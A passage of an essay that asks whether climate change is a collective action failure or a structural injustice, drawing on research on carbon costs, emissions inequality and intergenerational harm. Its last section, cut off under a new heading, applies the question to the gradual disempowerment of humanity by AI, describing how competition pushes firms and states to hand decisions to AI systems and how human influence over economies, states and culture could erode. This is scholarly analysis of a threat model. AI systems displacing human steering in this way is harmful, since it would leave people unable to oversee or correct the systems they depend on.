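They feed these results into a model of economic growth, which gives the present value of the damage from one ton at a discount rate of 2% a year. That comes to $226 for the United States and $216 for the European Union. To compare this with the cost of cutting emissions gradually until 2050, they spread the ton's release over the same period, which reduces both figures:

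| | Domestic damage per ton, gradual release | Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States, global temperature | $182 | 86% |
| European Union, global temperature | $174 | 84% |
| United States, local temperature | $18 | 30% |
| European Union, local temperature | $22 | 32% |

About 23% would be worth decarbonising even if warming did no damage, because some clean electricity and transport is already as cheap as the alternative. On the older estimates, concern for its own climate adds only 7 to 9 percentage points, so nearly all further progress depends on an agreement. On the new estimates, it adds more than 60 points.

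If Bilal and Känzig are right, large economies face no dilemma over most of their emissions. In the example of the five blocs, a bloc that spends $80 to cut a ton would get back $182 instead of $40, a net gain of $102 even if the other four do nothing. Not cooperating would no longer be the better choice, so the first condition for a collective action failure would not hold. The others would still benefit without paying, but that gives the bloc no reason to hold back, just as a shopkeeper who needs a light outside his door will install one even though it also helps the neighbours.

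A smaller dilemma would remain. On the same damage estimates, a ton emitted in 2024 costs the world $1,367, of which the United States bears about a sixth. The most expensive cuts, such as removing carbon dioxide directly from the air at more than $240 a ton, would be worth making for the world but not for any one country. The domestic cost of carbon is also lower for small economies, because they have less output to damage. A country with a fiftieth of America's output that suffered in the same proportion would save itself less than $5 for each ton it cut. Bilal and Känzig therefore still see an important role for international coordination.

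The figures are uncertain. Bilal and Känzig urge caution because the range of plausible effects is wide, and they use American abatement costs for both economies because they lack a comparable European estimate. Their method also infers the effects of lasting warming from short natural fluctuations over 60 years. It implies that 2°C of further warming by 2100 would leave output in each economy 51% lower than it would otherwise be. At 2% growth a year, people would still be about twice as rich as today, so even damage on this scale does not refute Heath's point about growth. The simple model also treats other countries' emissions as fixed, but if the United States burned less oil, the world price would fall and others would burn more. If that cancelled a fifth of each cut, the domestic gain would fall from $182 to about $146 a ton, still far above the older estimates.

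Estimates of climate damage can also turn out to be wrong. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published a prominent one in *Nature* in 2024 and retracted it after two published critiques. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they retracted it because the journal considered their revisions too large for a correction. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected the economic data and the method, and they intend to submit a new version. Bilal and Känzig's figures do not rest on that study.

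Free riding may have played a part in the past even if Bilal and Känzig's result holds up. Governments act on the costs and benefits they expect, and until recently most estimates implied that deep cuts would cost a country more than it gained unless others made them too. But if the government of a large economy now accepts the new figures and still does not act, it must have another reason. The industries that would lose may be strong enough to block the policy, or the people who would have to pay may expect to die before most of the benefits arrive.

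### Pricing carbon and penalising outsiders

The standard remedy is a price on carbon equal to the damage that each ton does worldwide. If that damage is $200, a firm that has to pay it will emit a ton only when doing so is worth more than $200 to the firm. Heath favours such a price, and he thinks that if governments use the revenue to compensate those who lose, it can satisfy his rule that nobody should end up worse off.

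No world authority can impose this price. Heath proposes a club of willing countries that share one carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. With the original figures for the five blocs, joining would be the better choice for an outsider if the tariff cost it more than $40 for each ton it failed to cut. The tariff would be a selective incentive like those Mancur Olson found in trade unions.

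*A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* goes further by attaching carbon pricing to existing trade agreements. Members would have to accept the whole package or see their trade agreements dissolved. The package must leave every member better off than dissolution would, and any transfers between members must come from the part of the carbon tax collected on trade. Posner and Weisbach's condition is similar, but it compares a treaty with the world without one, in which trade continues. Under this proposal, a country that would prefer today's trade rules with no carbon price may still count as better off, because it would lose even more if the trade agreements collapsed.

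Such threats can stop free riding, but they work best for countries with large markets. A poor country that sells most of its steel or cement to the club would have to adopt the carbon price or pay the tariff, even if it had contributed very little to warming. A rich country with many other customers could afford to refuse.

If Melnick is right, countries also need good information about which policies have worked and what they cost, and early success in one country could partly replace a penalty. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the largest economies can begin without a treaty, since most of the cuts would pay for themselves. If conflict at home is the main obstacle, as Aklin and Mildenberger believe, a government also has to overcome or compensate the industries that would lose, which a tariff on foreign steel will not do.

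## Climate change read as structural injustice

Inuit hunters have burned very little of the fuel that is melting the pack ice. As the ice shrinks and the weather gets harder to predict, travel becomes dangerous and communities lose access to their traditional hunting lands. These communities have almost no say over the oilfields and power stations responsible. Defenders of the structural reading think cases like this are central to climate change, and that a theory about governments waiting for one another to act misses what makes these cases unjust.

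The philosopher Säde Hormio summarises Robyn Eckersley's 2016 version of the argument in *Collective responsibility for climate change* (2023). For Eckersley, the main structural injustice is that the worst effects fall on many of the poorest communities, which have done least to cause them. Their marginal position in the economy and the system of states exposes them to most of the risks, gives them few of the benefits, and makes it hard for them to bring about changes that would protect them. A wealthy town downwind of a factory may also suffer from smoke it did not make, but it can hire lawyers and lobby the government. Eckersley's argument compares people's positions throughout, so it satisfies even the strict reading of Iris Marion Young's definition.

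In *Individual Responsibility and the Structural Harm of Climate Change* (Blog of the APA), Hormio contrasts climate change with a giant asteroid that will hit the Earth in three years. The scientists, engineers and politicians who could stop the asteroid did not cause it, and one invention, such as laser pulses that blow it up, would end the threat. But everyone in a position to solve climate change has helped to cause it, because people alive today have maintained and expanded the fossil fuel infrastructure they inherited. No single invention would be enough, since economies and institutions also have to change.

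The comparison shows that climate change is a structural harm rather than a misfortune, but not that it is an injustice. Garrett Hardin's herdsmen also ruined their own pasture and need new rules more than a new invention. Hormio therefore relies on Eckersley's point about unequal positions, and claims only that "certain aspects" of climate change are a structural injustice.

Kyle Powys Whyte, whose work Hormio discusses, argues that indigenous peoples face greater risks for reasons beyond where and how they live. He says that colonialism left many of these communities poor and marginalised, and that the institutions that support carbon-intensive industry also interfere with their ability to adapt. Sámi reindeer herders, for example, live in the Arctic, where temperatures have risen faster than the global average. Snow there now melts and refreezes, trapping the lichen that reindeer eat under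 hard ice. If borders or property rights keep a herder from moving to better pasture, the herder's losses are partly due to those restrictions, not just to bad luck with the ice.

Sardo (2023), in *Responsibility for climate justice*, asks who is responsible for changing such a structure. Sardo holds people responsible because they take part in, and benefit from, the carbon-intensive practices and institutions that make up the world economy. Sardo does not base responsibility on how much each person has caused, because one person's emissions make a marginal difference at best. But nearly everyone in a rich country takes part and benefits, so this test alone cannot determine how much more a coal investor owes than a bus driver. Sardo leaves room for principles of distribution, which would have to settle that.

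Sardo also thinks that the unequal spread of emissions and damage is only part of the injustice, because the people most vulnerable to warming are also dominated by the world economy and excluded from any meaningful say in how it works. Critics of Stephen Gardiner's *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011) similarly object that Gardiner concentrates on what some parties do to others and overlooks the relations of power on which fossil energy has long rested. An oil company that can drill in many places has power over a poor region that needs the jobs, and the region may suffer spills long before the fuel is burned and adds to warming. This could be unjust even if warming hurt everyone equally, but the injustice would then lie in how people produce fuel, not in the warming itself.

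### Who causes the warming

Premise 2 of the no-advantage argument is that a harm that falls on nearly everyone advantages no one. This can be tested against measurements of who emits, who loses and who profits.

Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, estimated what the climate of 2020 would have been if the richest people had emitted nothing since 1990. They subtracted each group's emissions from the world total and ran the remainder through a simple climate model 600 times. A second model turned the results into monthly temperatures and rainfall for each part of the world. The planet warmed by 0.61°C between 1990 and 2020, and they attribute most of this to the richest tenth:

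| Group (each includes the ones below it) | Share of the warming | Contribution per person, compared with the world average | Warming if everyone had emitted like this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 65% | 6.5 times | 2.9°C |
| Richest 1% | 20% | 20 times | 6.7°C |
| Richest 0.1% | 8% | 77 times | 12.2°C |

If everyone had emitted like the poorest half of humanity, there would have been hardly any warming after 1990. A separate estimate in *Climate plunder* (Ghosh, Nazareth and colleagues, 2025) is that someone in the richest 0.1% emits more in a day than someone in the poorest half does in a year.

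Schöngart and colleagues also counted months so hot that they would have occurred once a century before industrialisation. In the hottest part of the year, the emissions of the richest tenth of Americans have added about 2.5 such months per century in both the Amazon and southeast Africa. The emissions of the richest tenth of Chinese people have added about 2.7 in each region.

These figures depend on how emissions are assigned to people. Schöngart and colleagues assign most emissions to consumers, but assign those from firms' capital investment to the firms' owners. Because they lack data, they assume that rich and poor people emit the same mix of gases. They also decline to say what a fair level of emissions would be. The richest tenth of the world is a broad group that includes Americans and Europeans who are not in the richest tenth of their own populations.

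Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Inequality Report 2025*, assign emissions to owners rather than consumers. Someone who owns half of a cement company is responsible for half of its emissions, whoever buys the cement. By this method, the richest 1% account for 41% of the emissions from privately owned capital, compared with 15% of emissions when they are assigned to consumers. The poorest half account for 3% instead of 10%.

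The 41% is a share of the emissions from privately owned capital, which produces only about 58% of the world's emissions, so the richest 1% own the sources of about 24% of the total. The method also leaves out the petrol people burn in their own cars, so it attributes a refinery's emissions to the oil company's shareholders but not the exhaust from the petrol it sells. Neither method can settle whether the driver or the shareholder is responsible for the exhaust, because that is partly a moral question. Both methods show, however, that the poorest half of the world has caused very little of the problem.

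### Who bears the losses

*Global warming has increased global economic inequality* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2019), an influential early study, compared countries' actual incomes from 1961 to 2010 with those in a modelled world without warming. It estimated that warming had cut income per person by roughly 17% to 31% across the poorest four tenths of the global distribution and widened the gap between the richest and poorest countries by about 25%. In the model, warming slows growth in hot countries and speeds it up in cool ones. If this is right, some rich northern countries have gained outright from warming, and premise 2 is false on any meaning of "advantage".

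Later research makes that conclusion less secure. One earlier projection, based on a similar relationship between temperature and growth, showed inequality between countries rising by 118% by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. *Distribution of climate damages in convergence-consistent growth projections* (2025) accounts for how poorer economies tend to catch up with richer ones, and finds a rise of only 8%. Economists also disagree about who loses most. Some find that temperature has nearly the same effect in rich and poor regions, and some estimates based on global temperature show output falling in rich countries and rising in many poor ones.

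Research on heatwaves finds that both rich and poor regions lose income, but poor regions lose a larger share. In *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, Callahan and Mankin (2022) combined regional economic data with temperatures on the hottest days of each year from 1992 to 2013. They estimate that human-caused extreme heat cost the poorest tenth of regions 8% of income per person a year, and the richest tenth 3.5%.

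Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *Global Income Inequality by 2050*, project how future losses will fall on different income groups. In their high-damage scenario, the groups bear these shares of the losses in 2050:

| Income group | Share of losses in money | Share of losses relative to income |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | 32% | 75% |
| Middle 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Richest 10% | 31% | 3% |

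The second column adds up the percentages of income that people lose, so larger groups count for more. The average person in the poorest half loses about five times as large a share of income as the average person in the richest tenth, which is a big difference but much smaller than the ratio of 75 to 3. In money, the richer person loses nearly five times as much.

Bothe and colleagues also assume part of the inequality they project. Within each country, they use an earlier estimate under which someone with twice the income loses only about 1.6 times as much money, so poorer people lose a larger share of their income. The size of the effect depends heavily on the damage model. Without further climate damage, the poorest half of humanity would receive 11.1% of world income in 2050. That share falls to 10.3% in the low-damage scenario and 5.8% in the high-damage one.

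### Owners who gain from delay

Some people do make money from fossil fuels. Chancel and colleagues cite an estimate that half of American fossil fuel profits from the 2022 energy crisis went to the richest 1%, and 1% to the poorest half. They also cite a finding that high-emission companies return about 4.4 percentage points a year more to investors than low-emission companies. Investors may demand this extra return because governments might one day restrict such companies. If governments keep delaying those restrictions, investors are paid for a risk that never materialises.

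According to Hormio, large fossil fuel producers have also lobbied against climate laws, and the industry has copied the tobacco companies' methods to spread doubt about the science, both in an effort to delay restrictions. She reports Stephanie Collins's argument that states commit an injustice when they fail to restrain high-emitting companies. Collins thinks the largest producers have duties because this failure has raised their profits, even apart from any harm they have done.

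Most rich people, however, have little to lose from a rapid end to fossil fuels. World Inequality Lab's *Climate, a Capital Problem* reports that oil and gas producers' assets could lose $7 trillion to $12 trillion in value if the world limited warming to 1.5°C. Wealthy investors in rich countries own most of the assets at risk, but their losses would be only about 0.4% of their net worth. Those with a strong interest in delay are a narrower group that includes managers, specialised investors and workers whose jobs depend on the industry. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's picture of conflict within countries better than a simple division between rich and poor.

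The owners include governments as well as private investors, and not all of them are in rich countries. Governments own about a third of the assets at risk, and state-controlled companies such as Saudi Aramco and Gazprom are among the largest producers. China accounts for nearly 60% of new coal projects.

Some fossil fuel owners are like the user in the shared-resource example whose private gain of 15 leaves him ahead even after his share of the damage. Many other rich people may be more like the user who gains 8 and ends up losing, though less than everyone else. We can't tell from profit figures how many people are in each position, because the figures don't subtract what the owners lose from warming. But premise 2 fails in both cases if "advantage" means being better placed than others, as Young's definition requires.

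### If the rich lose badly too

Warming could become severe enough to greatly harm rich people too. Someone might then argue that the injustice would fade as everyone came to share the same disaster.

Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, give some idea of what this would look like. Most economic models assume that only a country's own weather affects its economy. But a country with a failed harvest usually imports food from places that had a better year, which becomes harder if many countries have bad weather at once. Neal and colleagues added worldwide weather to three well-known models and compared a future of very high emissions with one of low emissions. The table gives the range of effects on countries' income per person in 2100:

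| What affects growth in the model | Own weather only | Worldwide weather added |
|---|---|---|
| How hot the country is | −82% to +139% | −97% to −43% |
| How much its temperature changes | −21% to +3% | −56% to −11% |
| How far its temperature departs from a 50-year average | −7% to −2% | −20% to −17% |

When the models include worldwide weather, no country gains in any of them, and Europe and the United States suffer severe losses in two. But in those two, the losses also become more unequal. In the first model, the least affected country keeps 57% of the income it would otherwise have had and the worst affected keeps 3%, a ratio of 19, compared with about 13 when the model includes only local weather. In the second model, the ratio rises from about 1.3 to 2. All countries lose nearly the same percentage only in the third model.

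Losses that fall on everyone can still be unequal, though the exact figures are very uncertain. The second model takes its form from the retracted *Nature* study, but Neal and colleagues used different economic data.

Even equal percentage losses would leave people in very different positions. According to Chancel and colleagues, adults in the richest tenth of the world own an average of €1.3 million, and those in the poorest half €3,365. If everyone lost 40% of their wealth, the average adult in the richest tenth would still have €780,000 and could move to a cooler place or rebuild on higher ground. The average adult in the poorest half would have about €2,000 and might not be able to replace a roof.

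The World Inequality Lab notes that wealthy households can spread their investments, relocate and rely on insurance or public compensation, but even in rich economies insurance covers only about 35% of climate losses. If warming caused a collapse in which money, borders and property no longer protected anyone, rich and poor might be equally exposed. The part of Eckersley's complaint that concerns unequal exposure could then disappear, but the rest would remain, because the poor would still have done far less to cause the collapse and had less power to prevent it.

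### The part of the harm that everyone shares

A defender of the collective action reading can accept the evidence of inequality but reply that it shows an injustice only in how the harm is distributed. Suppose warming costs rich people 10% of their income and poor people 30%. The extra 20 points that poor people lose may be unjust, but everyone loses the first 10, and inequality cannot explain what is wrong with that shared loss.

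The harm that people share could be large. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that each degree of warming cuts world output by more than 20% in the long run. If the structural reading covers only differences in how much people are harmed, it may leave out much of the damage.

There is also evidence that solving the collective action problem would not end the injustice. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* models a world in which all countries cooperate and keep warming below 2°C, which is roughly what a successful agreement would achieve. In that model, the poorest countries still lose more than 20% of their output. Conversely, rich countries could compensate poor ones until everyone lost the same share of income, and the planet would go on warming.

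But people who suffer equal losses may not have contributed equally to causing them. When a rich investor and a poor farmer each lose 10%, the investor has helped cause both losses and has benefited from the emissions, while the farmer has caused almost none of the damage and benefited little. She therefore has a complaint about her whole loss, not just any part that exceeds his. This is why the same 10% loss can be part of a structural injustice to her but not to him.

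This answer works well for the poorest half of the world, but less well for people who have emitted a lot and now suffer from the emissions of people like themselves. They might complain that others are free riding, as Heath would, or that governments failed to protect them, but they cannot plausibly say that the structure has put them at a disadvantage. Hormio's claim about "certain aspects" of climate change fits this result better than the claim that the whole harm is a structural injustice.

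### Changing who owns and who decides

Sardo wants people to organise politically to change the structure, as well as share the costs of cutting emissions and adapting to warming. In *Climate change as a structural social problem*, Fedoseev gives a reason to organise. Any solution needs powerful agents to carry it out, but constraints stop those agents from doing so. A minister who wants to close coal mines may depend on the votes of mining towns and the taxes the mines pay. Fedoseev calls this the problem of agency, and thinks a powerful social movement has the best chance of overcoming it.

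Chancel and colleagues propose more specific measures: a ban on new fossil fuel investment, a tax on the carbon content of people's assets, and large public investment in clean energy. A carbon price of the kind Heath favours makes polluting more expensive but does not determine who will own what replaces it. The World Inequality Lab projects that if the richest 1% paid for and owned all the new climate investments, their share of the world's wealth would rise from about 38% to 46% by 2050. If governments did so instead, that share would fall to 26%. A carbon price could therefore end the overuse of the atmosphere while making ownership more concentrated.

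These measures have problems. To tax or restrict investments, governments must know who the owners are, and Chancel and colleagues report that an average of four legal entities, and sometimes as many as 13, stand between a fossil fuel asset and its final owner. Public ownership does not guarantee low emissions, as Saudi Aramco and Gazprom show. And if only some countries ban new oilfields, the price of oil may rise and make drilling more profitable in the others. Chancel and colleagues think that countries can begin without a global agreement, for example by restricting their own residents' fossil fuel investments abroad. But a movement that won power in one country would still need other governments to cooperate to stop new drilling everywhere.

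## When early people gain and later people lose

Many of the people whom today's emissions will harm are not yet born. Suppose that warming eventually leaves everyone then alive equally poor, long after the people who profited from coal and oil have died. No group living at that time would be better placed than another, so the strict reading of Iris Marion Young's definition might seem to rule out structural injustice.

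In a simple example, three generations never overlap, and everyone within a generation is equally rich and powerful. A generation that burns coal gains 10 but damages later ones. If the first burns coal, the second and third each lose 8. If the second burns coal, the third loses 12. The third has no coal left, so it has no decision to make.

| Who burns coal | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
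|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | +10 | −12 |
| Only the first | +10 | −8 | −8 |
| Both | +10 | +2 | −20 |

Each of the first two generations gains 10 by burning coal, whatever the other does, so both burn it, and the three generations end at +10, +2 and −20. In the last period alone, everyone is at −20 and nobody has an advantage. These people resemble the ten users of a shared resource who all end at −7, except that those users harmed one another and nobody in the third generation has burned any coal. Over all three periods, the burning leaves the first generation 30 better off than the third.

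Young writes that social processes threaten some people "at the same time" as they enable others. Taken literally, this would exclude the third generation, because the people the process enabled are dead. But the phrase can also mean "while also", and the literal reading has odd results. Suppose a mining company poisons a valley's wells, pays out its profits and closes, and its last shareholder dies the day before the villagers fall ill. The villagers' complaint can hardly depend on whether he lived another week. This case differs in that the company is an ordinary culprit, whereas the first generation may have been millions of people heating their homes. But a social structure usually outlasts the people in it, so it makes little sense to judge one by a single moment.

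### Why the generations cannot strike a bargain

Climate change looks like a tragedy of the commons if each country is a single player that lives for ever and cares equally about all its citizens, born and unborn. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) asks what happens if governments favour the living instead. Living people get most of the benefit of cheap energy, while much of the damage comes later. Gardiner cites an estimate that 17% to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years, and 7% after 100,000.

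In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would rather have everyone hold back than no one. Gardiner argues that if generations do not overlap, this is true of almost every generation but not the first, which suffers no pollution from predecessors. In the example, if every generation held back, the first would go from +10 to 0, and even the second would be worse off by 2.

Suppose the first generation's coal did 12 of damage to the second instead of 8. The second would end at −2, and would prefer that neither had burned any. But the first generation has already burned its coal by the time the second can choose. The second gets −12 if it burns none and −2 if it burns coal too, so it burns coal and damages the next generation in turn. Gardiner calls this a domino effect, because once the first generation refuses to cooperate, each later one has no reason to cooperate.

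The usual remedies for a commons do not work across generations. Herdsmen can fine a neighbour who overgrazes or refuse to help him next year, but the third generation cannot fine the first and has no favours to return or withhold. If it also has no way to pay the first generation, no bargain between them can benefit both, so the outcome is not a collective action failure.

In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, a later reply to critics, Gardiner (2013) rejects the label "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma" for this reason. He prefers the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which living people take benefits for themselves and leave the burdens to their successors.

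Suppose a ton of emissions does $20 of damage to people now alive and $180 to people who come later. The best climate treaty for the living would require every cut that costs less than $20 a ton and none that costs more. It would solve the collective action problem among today's countries but leave most of the damage in place. As Gardiner points out, a generation that solves its own commons problem hasn't shown any interest in solving the one between generations.

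More trust between governments might not help either. Two of the critics, Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler, recommend modelling part of climate politics as a stag hunt, an assurance problem in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch a stag. This model suggests that governments are settling for hares because they do not trust one another. Gardiner replies that if governments care mainly about their present citizens, weak climate agreements may already be the stag, the outcome those governments want.

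Gardiner also suspects that the commons picture is popular partly because it suits the living, since it draws attention to disputes between countries and away from what all those countries are doing to their descendants. This is a reason to examine the picture carefully, but it doesn't show that the picture is wrong. The pure version of his own problem is also a simplification, because real generations overlap and warming already harms people who are alive. Part of the damage therefore falls on people who could agree to prevent it.

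### Whether the living dominate the unborn

Gardiner describes what each generation has reason to do, but others think the imbalance of power between generations matters more. In a master's thesis, *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, Ojanen (2019) argues that an account based on cooperation obscures this imbalance. According to Ojanen, people alive today dominate later people because nothing stops them from using their power however they like, and this would be objectionable even if they did no harm.

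In *Domination across Space and Time*, Nolt (2019) compares greenhouse gases with smallpox. The people of western Eurasia came to dominate much of the world partly by spreading the disease, often unintentionally. Nolt argues that people today likewise dominate distant generations through the gases they emit. The comparison supports the idea that domination can work at a distance and without a plan. But Europeans also came back with soldiers, settlers and governors. If their ships had brought smallpox once and never returned, the survivors would have suffered a catastrophe, but it is less clear that anyone would have dominated them.

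That is the main objection to Nolt's claim. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea of domination to the Roman word *dominatio*, which named the relationship between a master and a slave. A master can change his mind from day to day, so a slave has to watch his moods and try to please him. The first and third generations have no such relationship, because the first no longer has any power by the time the third exists.

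Nolt appeals to relativity, which has no single present moment for the whole universe, to answer the point that later people do not yet exist. This may weaken the idea that only what exists now is real, but later people still can't affect earlier people. All observers would agree that the coal burned before the great-grandchildren were born.

Katz (2019), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, distinguishes domination as an outcome from domination as a relation, and finds that both ideas can coherently apply to people not yet born. But applying them requires different choices from those Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett make about how to define domination and what is wrong with it. The claim that emitters dominate posterity is therefore not a simple application of Pettit's and Lovett's theories.

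Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that a one-way influence can be a social relation. They discuss Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example of several Robinson Crusoes who live on separate islands and can send one another food by raft but never meet. They agree with him that ideals of social equality do not apply to the Crusoes. But they think generations are different, because earlier people continually and knowingly influence later people's most important interests.

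This reply works better for earlier and later people as classes than for any two generations. Some people are always making decisions that their successors will have to live with, so the earlier class never stops influencing the later one. But the first generation in the example burns its coal and dies. Whether it dominated the third depends on whether one class of people can dominate another even if their members never meet.

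Someone might also say that the power evens out, since each generation is subject to its predecessors and then has power over its successors. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns answer that a family does not become equal because its abused children will one day be able to abuse their own. In the example, the third generation also never has power over any successors.

### Date of birth as a social position

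People don't choose when they are born, but their date of birth, like a social position in Young's sense, gives them certain powers, options and risks. People born early enough can burn coal, while those born later can only adapt to the resulting heat.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say that the year of someone's birth is no more relevant to their standing as an equal than their postcode, surname or skin colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers likewise object to giving people's well-being less weight because they live later, although some defend special obligations to those near in time. But even if date of birth is a bad reason to care less about someone, that does not make it a social position, since shoe size is also a bad reason and is not a social position.

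A stronger objection is that time, not society, determines who comes first. A landlord's power to evict depends on property law, which people can change, but no law could let the third generation live before the first. But what the first generation can do with its head start depends on social arrangements. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns mention proposals for parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and constitutional provisions to protect people not yet born. If rules like these had kept the first generation from doing more than 2 of damage to each of its successors, the generations would have lived in the same order, but their positions would have been much less unequal. Living people would still have to make and follow such rules, so the protection could never be complete.

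A place in the line of inheritance, unlike the date itself, can therefore be a social position to the extent that rules and practices determine what earlier people may do to later ones. It can also limit people's options in the way Young describes. Gardiner imagines a later generation in such danger that it must emit more greenhouse gas to protect itself, even though this will harm people who come after it. That generation would be harming others under pressure from a situation it did not create, much as Young's subcontractors pass on pressure from big clothing brands.

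Being born later may still be an advantage overall. As Joseph Heath points out, people in 2100 will probably be richer than people today. Suppose the first generation starts with 50, while the third starts with 100 because it inherits more knowledge and machinery. After the gains and losses from coal, they would end with 60 and 80. The third generation would still be richer than the people who harmed it, so the coal would not have left it deprived by comparison.

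Althorpe and Finneron-Burns do not think a wealth gap between generations that never meet matters to social equality, whichever generation is richer. A rich landlord can use his wealth to control a poor tenant, but a rich generation has no more control over poor successors than over rich ones. They object to unchecked power, which the first generation has even over successors who will be richer. If later people end up poor, the unequal opportunities are enough to meet Young's condition. If they end up rich, the case for structural injustice on the strict reading depends on whether the first generation dominated them, which is the more disputed claim.

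### People who would otherwise not exist

Saying that the third generation has lost 20 means comparing it with a world in which nobody burned coal. But after a few generations, that world would have contained different people, because each person grows from a particular sperm and egg, and energy policy affects how people travel, whom they meet and when they have children. If members of the third generation have lives worth living, they cannot easily say that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Derek Parfit made this difficulty, called the non-identity problem, well known in 1984.

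Philosophers have proposed several answers. One is that an action can harm people by leaving them below a decent minimum, even if it does not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, a baby born in the valley with the poisoned wells could have a complaint even if its parents met only because of the mine.

The problem casts doubt on the baseline, and so on claims about who has gained or lost, but not on comparisons between the positions people actually hold. If all three generations start with 50, they end with 60, 52 and 30, and the third is in a worse position than the first whoever its members are. Young's definition requires this kind of comparison. But the inequality does not explain how members of the third generation can complain about their position if their only alternative was not to exist.

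### Efficiency without sacrifice

Gardiner's argument also assumes that later people cannot repay earlier ones. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley disagree. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), they imagine that the wind carries smog from the factories of Windward Island to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay the Windward Islanders to emit less, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything across. Now suppose that the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind. They can then cut the smog a little and keep some of the gifts, and both islands will be better off.

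Living people also leave their successors good things, such as roads, cities and unused natural resources. Broome and Foley propose that living people invest less in ordinary capital and more in insulation and wind farms, without consuming less overall. Later people would inherit fewer roads but a cleaner atmosphere, and would gain on balance. A new World Climate Bank would issue very long-term bonds to finance the change and compensate those who would otherwise lose from it.

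Even selfish people could receive compensation if generations overlapped. The young could pay their elders larger pensions and later collect larger pensions themselves, which would pass the cost down to the people who benefit from the cleaner air.

In the coal example, suppose each generation had planned to leave later generations large gifts, which the figures so far don't include. The first generation now burns no coal and cuts its gifts by 12, giving the second and third 6 less each. The second also burns no coal and gives the third 11 less.

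| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both burn coal | +10 | +2 | −20 | −8 |
| Neither does, and both keep back gifts | +12 | +5 | −17 | 0 |
| Neither does, and all gifts arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone gains from the change in the second row, so burning the coal was inefficient in the economist's sense that some people could have done better without anyone doing worse. If such payments are possible, the example is a collective action failure, at least in the sense that allows for compensation. It is an unusual one because the first generation could make the improvement without waiting for other generations. If it doesn't, the obstacle must be within that generation. For example, the people who burn the coal may not be the ones who leave the gifts, and may refuse to stop unless someone pays them. That would explain why Broome and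 Foley want a bank.

Rob Lawlor objects that the proposal depends on assumptions people can reasonably challenge, and that it could harm both present and future generations. Broome himself found a difficulty in the non-identity problem. His *Efficiency and Future Generations* (2018) shows that if a policy changes who will exist, it may no longer make sense to ask whether it is worse for anyone. Everyone who would live under one policy might prefer it, and everyone who would live under the other might prefer that one, so each policy counts as an improvement on the other.

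Broome therefore uses a weaker test. A change passes if it is better for at least one living person and worse for none, and if future people together inherit resources that are at least as beneficial. Passing this test does not guarantee that later people will be as well off. If the change led to a larger population, the same resources would be shared among more people, and every future person could be worse off than the people who would have lived without the change.

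Broome and Foley recommend compensating emitters because decades of negotiations suggest that governments will not accept a sacrifice. They think emitters have no right to this compensation, and they never claim that the proposal is fair. They write that if someone harms you every day until you pay them to stop, you are both better off but the injustice remains. Similarly, in the table, the waste of 8 has gone, but the first generation is still 29 ahead of the third, which has paid for relief from a harm it did nothing to cause.

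The third generation may have a complaint about receiving a smaller gift even if nobody is entitled to a gift. An uncle who is free to leave his niece nothing still wrongs her if he cuts her inheritance to compensate himself for no longer dumping rubbish in her garden.

Injustice can also exist without inefficiency. Suppose the wind is too strong for people downwind to send payments to the Windward Islanders, who in turn send no gifts they could hold back. Any cut in smog would then leave the Windward Islanders worse off, so the smog is efficient. It is still unjust, because they are filling other people's air with smoke.

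## AI disempowerment read as a collective action failure

A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care little about them. Kulveit and colleagues base their forecast of gradual disempowerment on this kind of dependence. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. They ask what would happen if these systems could run without people, and do not judge whether the systems are just.

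### How the need for people could disappear

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to others. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people can. Unless governments redistributed a great deal, households would then have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what households want.

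Firms and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI are at a competitive disadvantage. A firm whose managers check every investment and order will be slower than a rival that lets AI systems decide, and may lose customers to it. A country that keeps people in charge of defence and economic planning may likewise fall behind others. The change can begin before the technology is ready. If students and employers expect AI to take over a kind of work, students stop learning the skills for it and employers stop training people in them, which makes the replacement more likely.

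People could lose political influence in a similar way. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens, and governments funded by taxes from AI would too. Automated weapons and surveillance would also largely free rulers from the worry that soldiers and police might refuse orders. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but it could last much longer if AI systems kept spreading it.

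These losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to weaken the laws and attitudes that restrain them. Repairing one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy coffee, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

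### Losing influence without losing wealth

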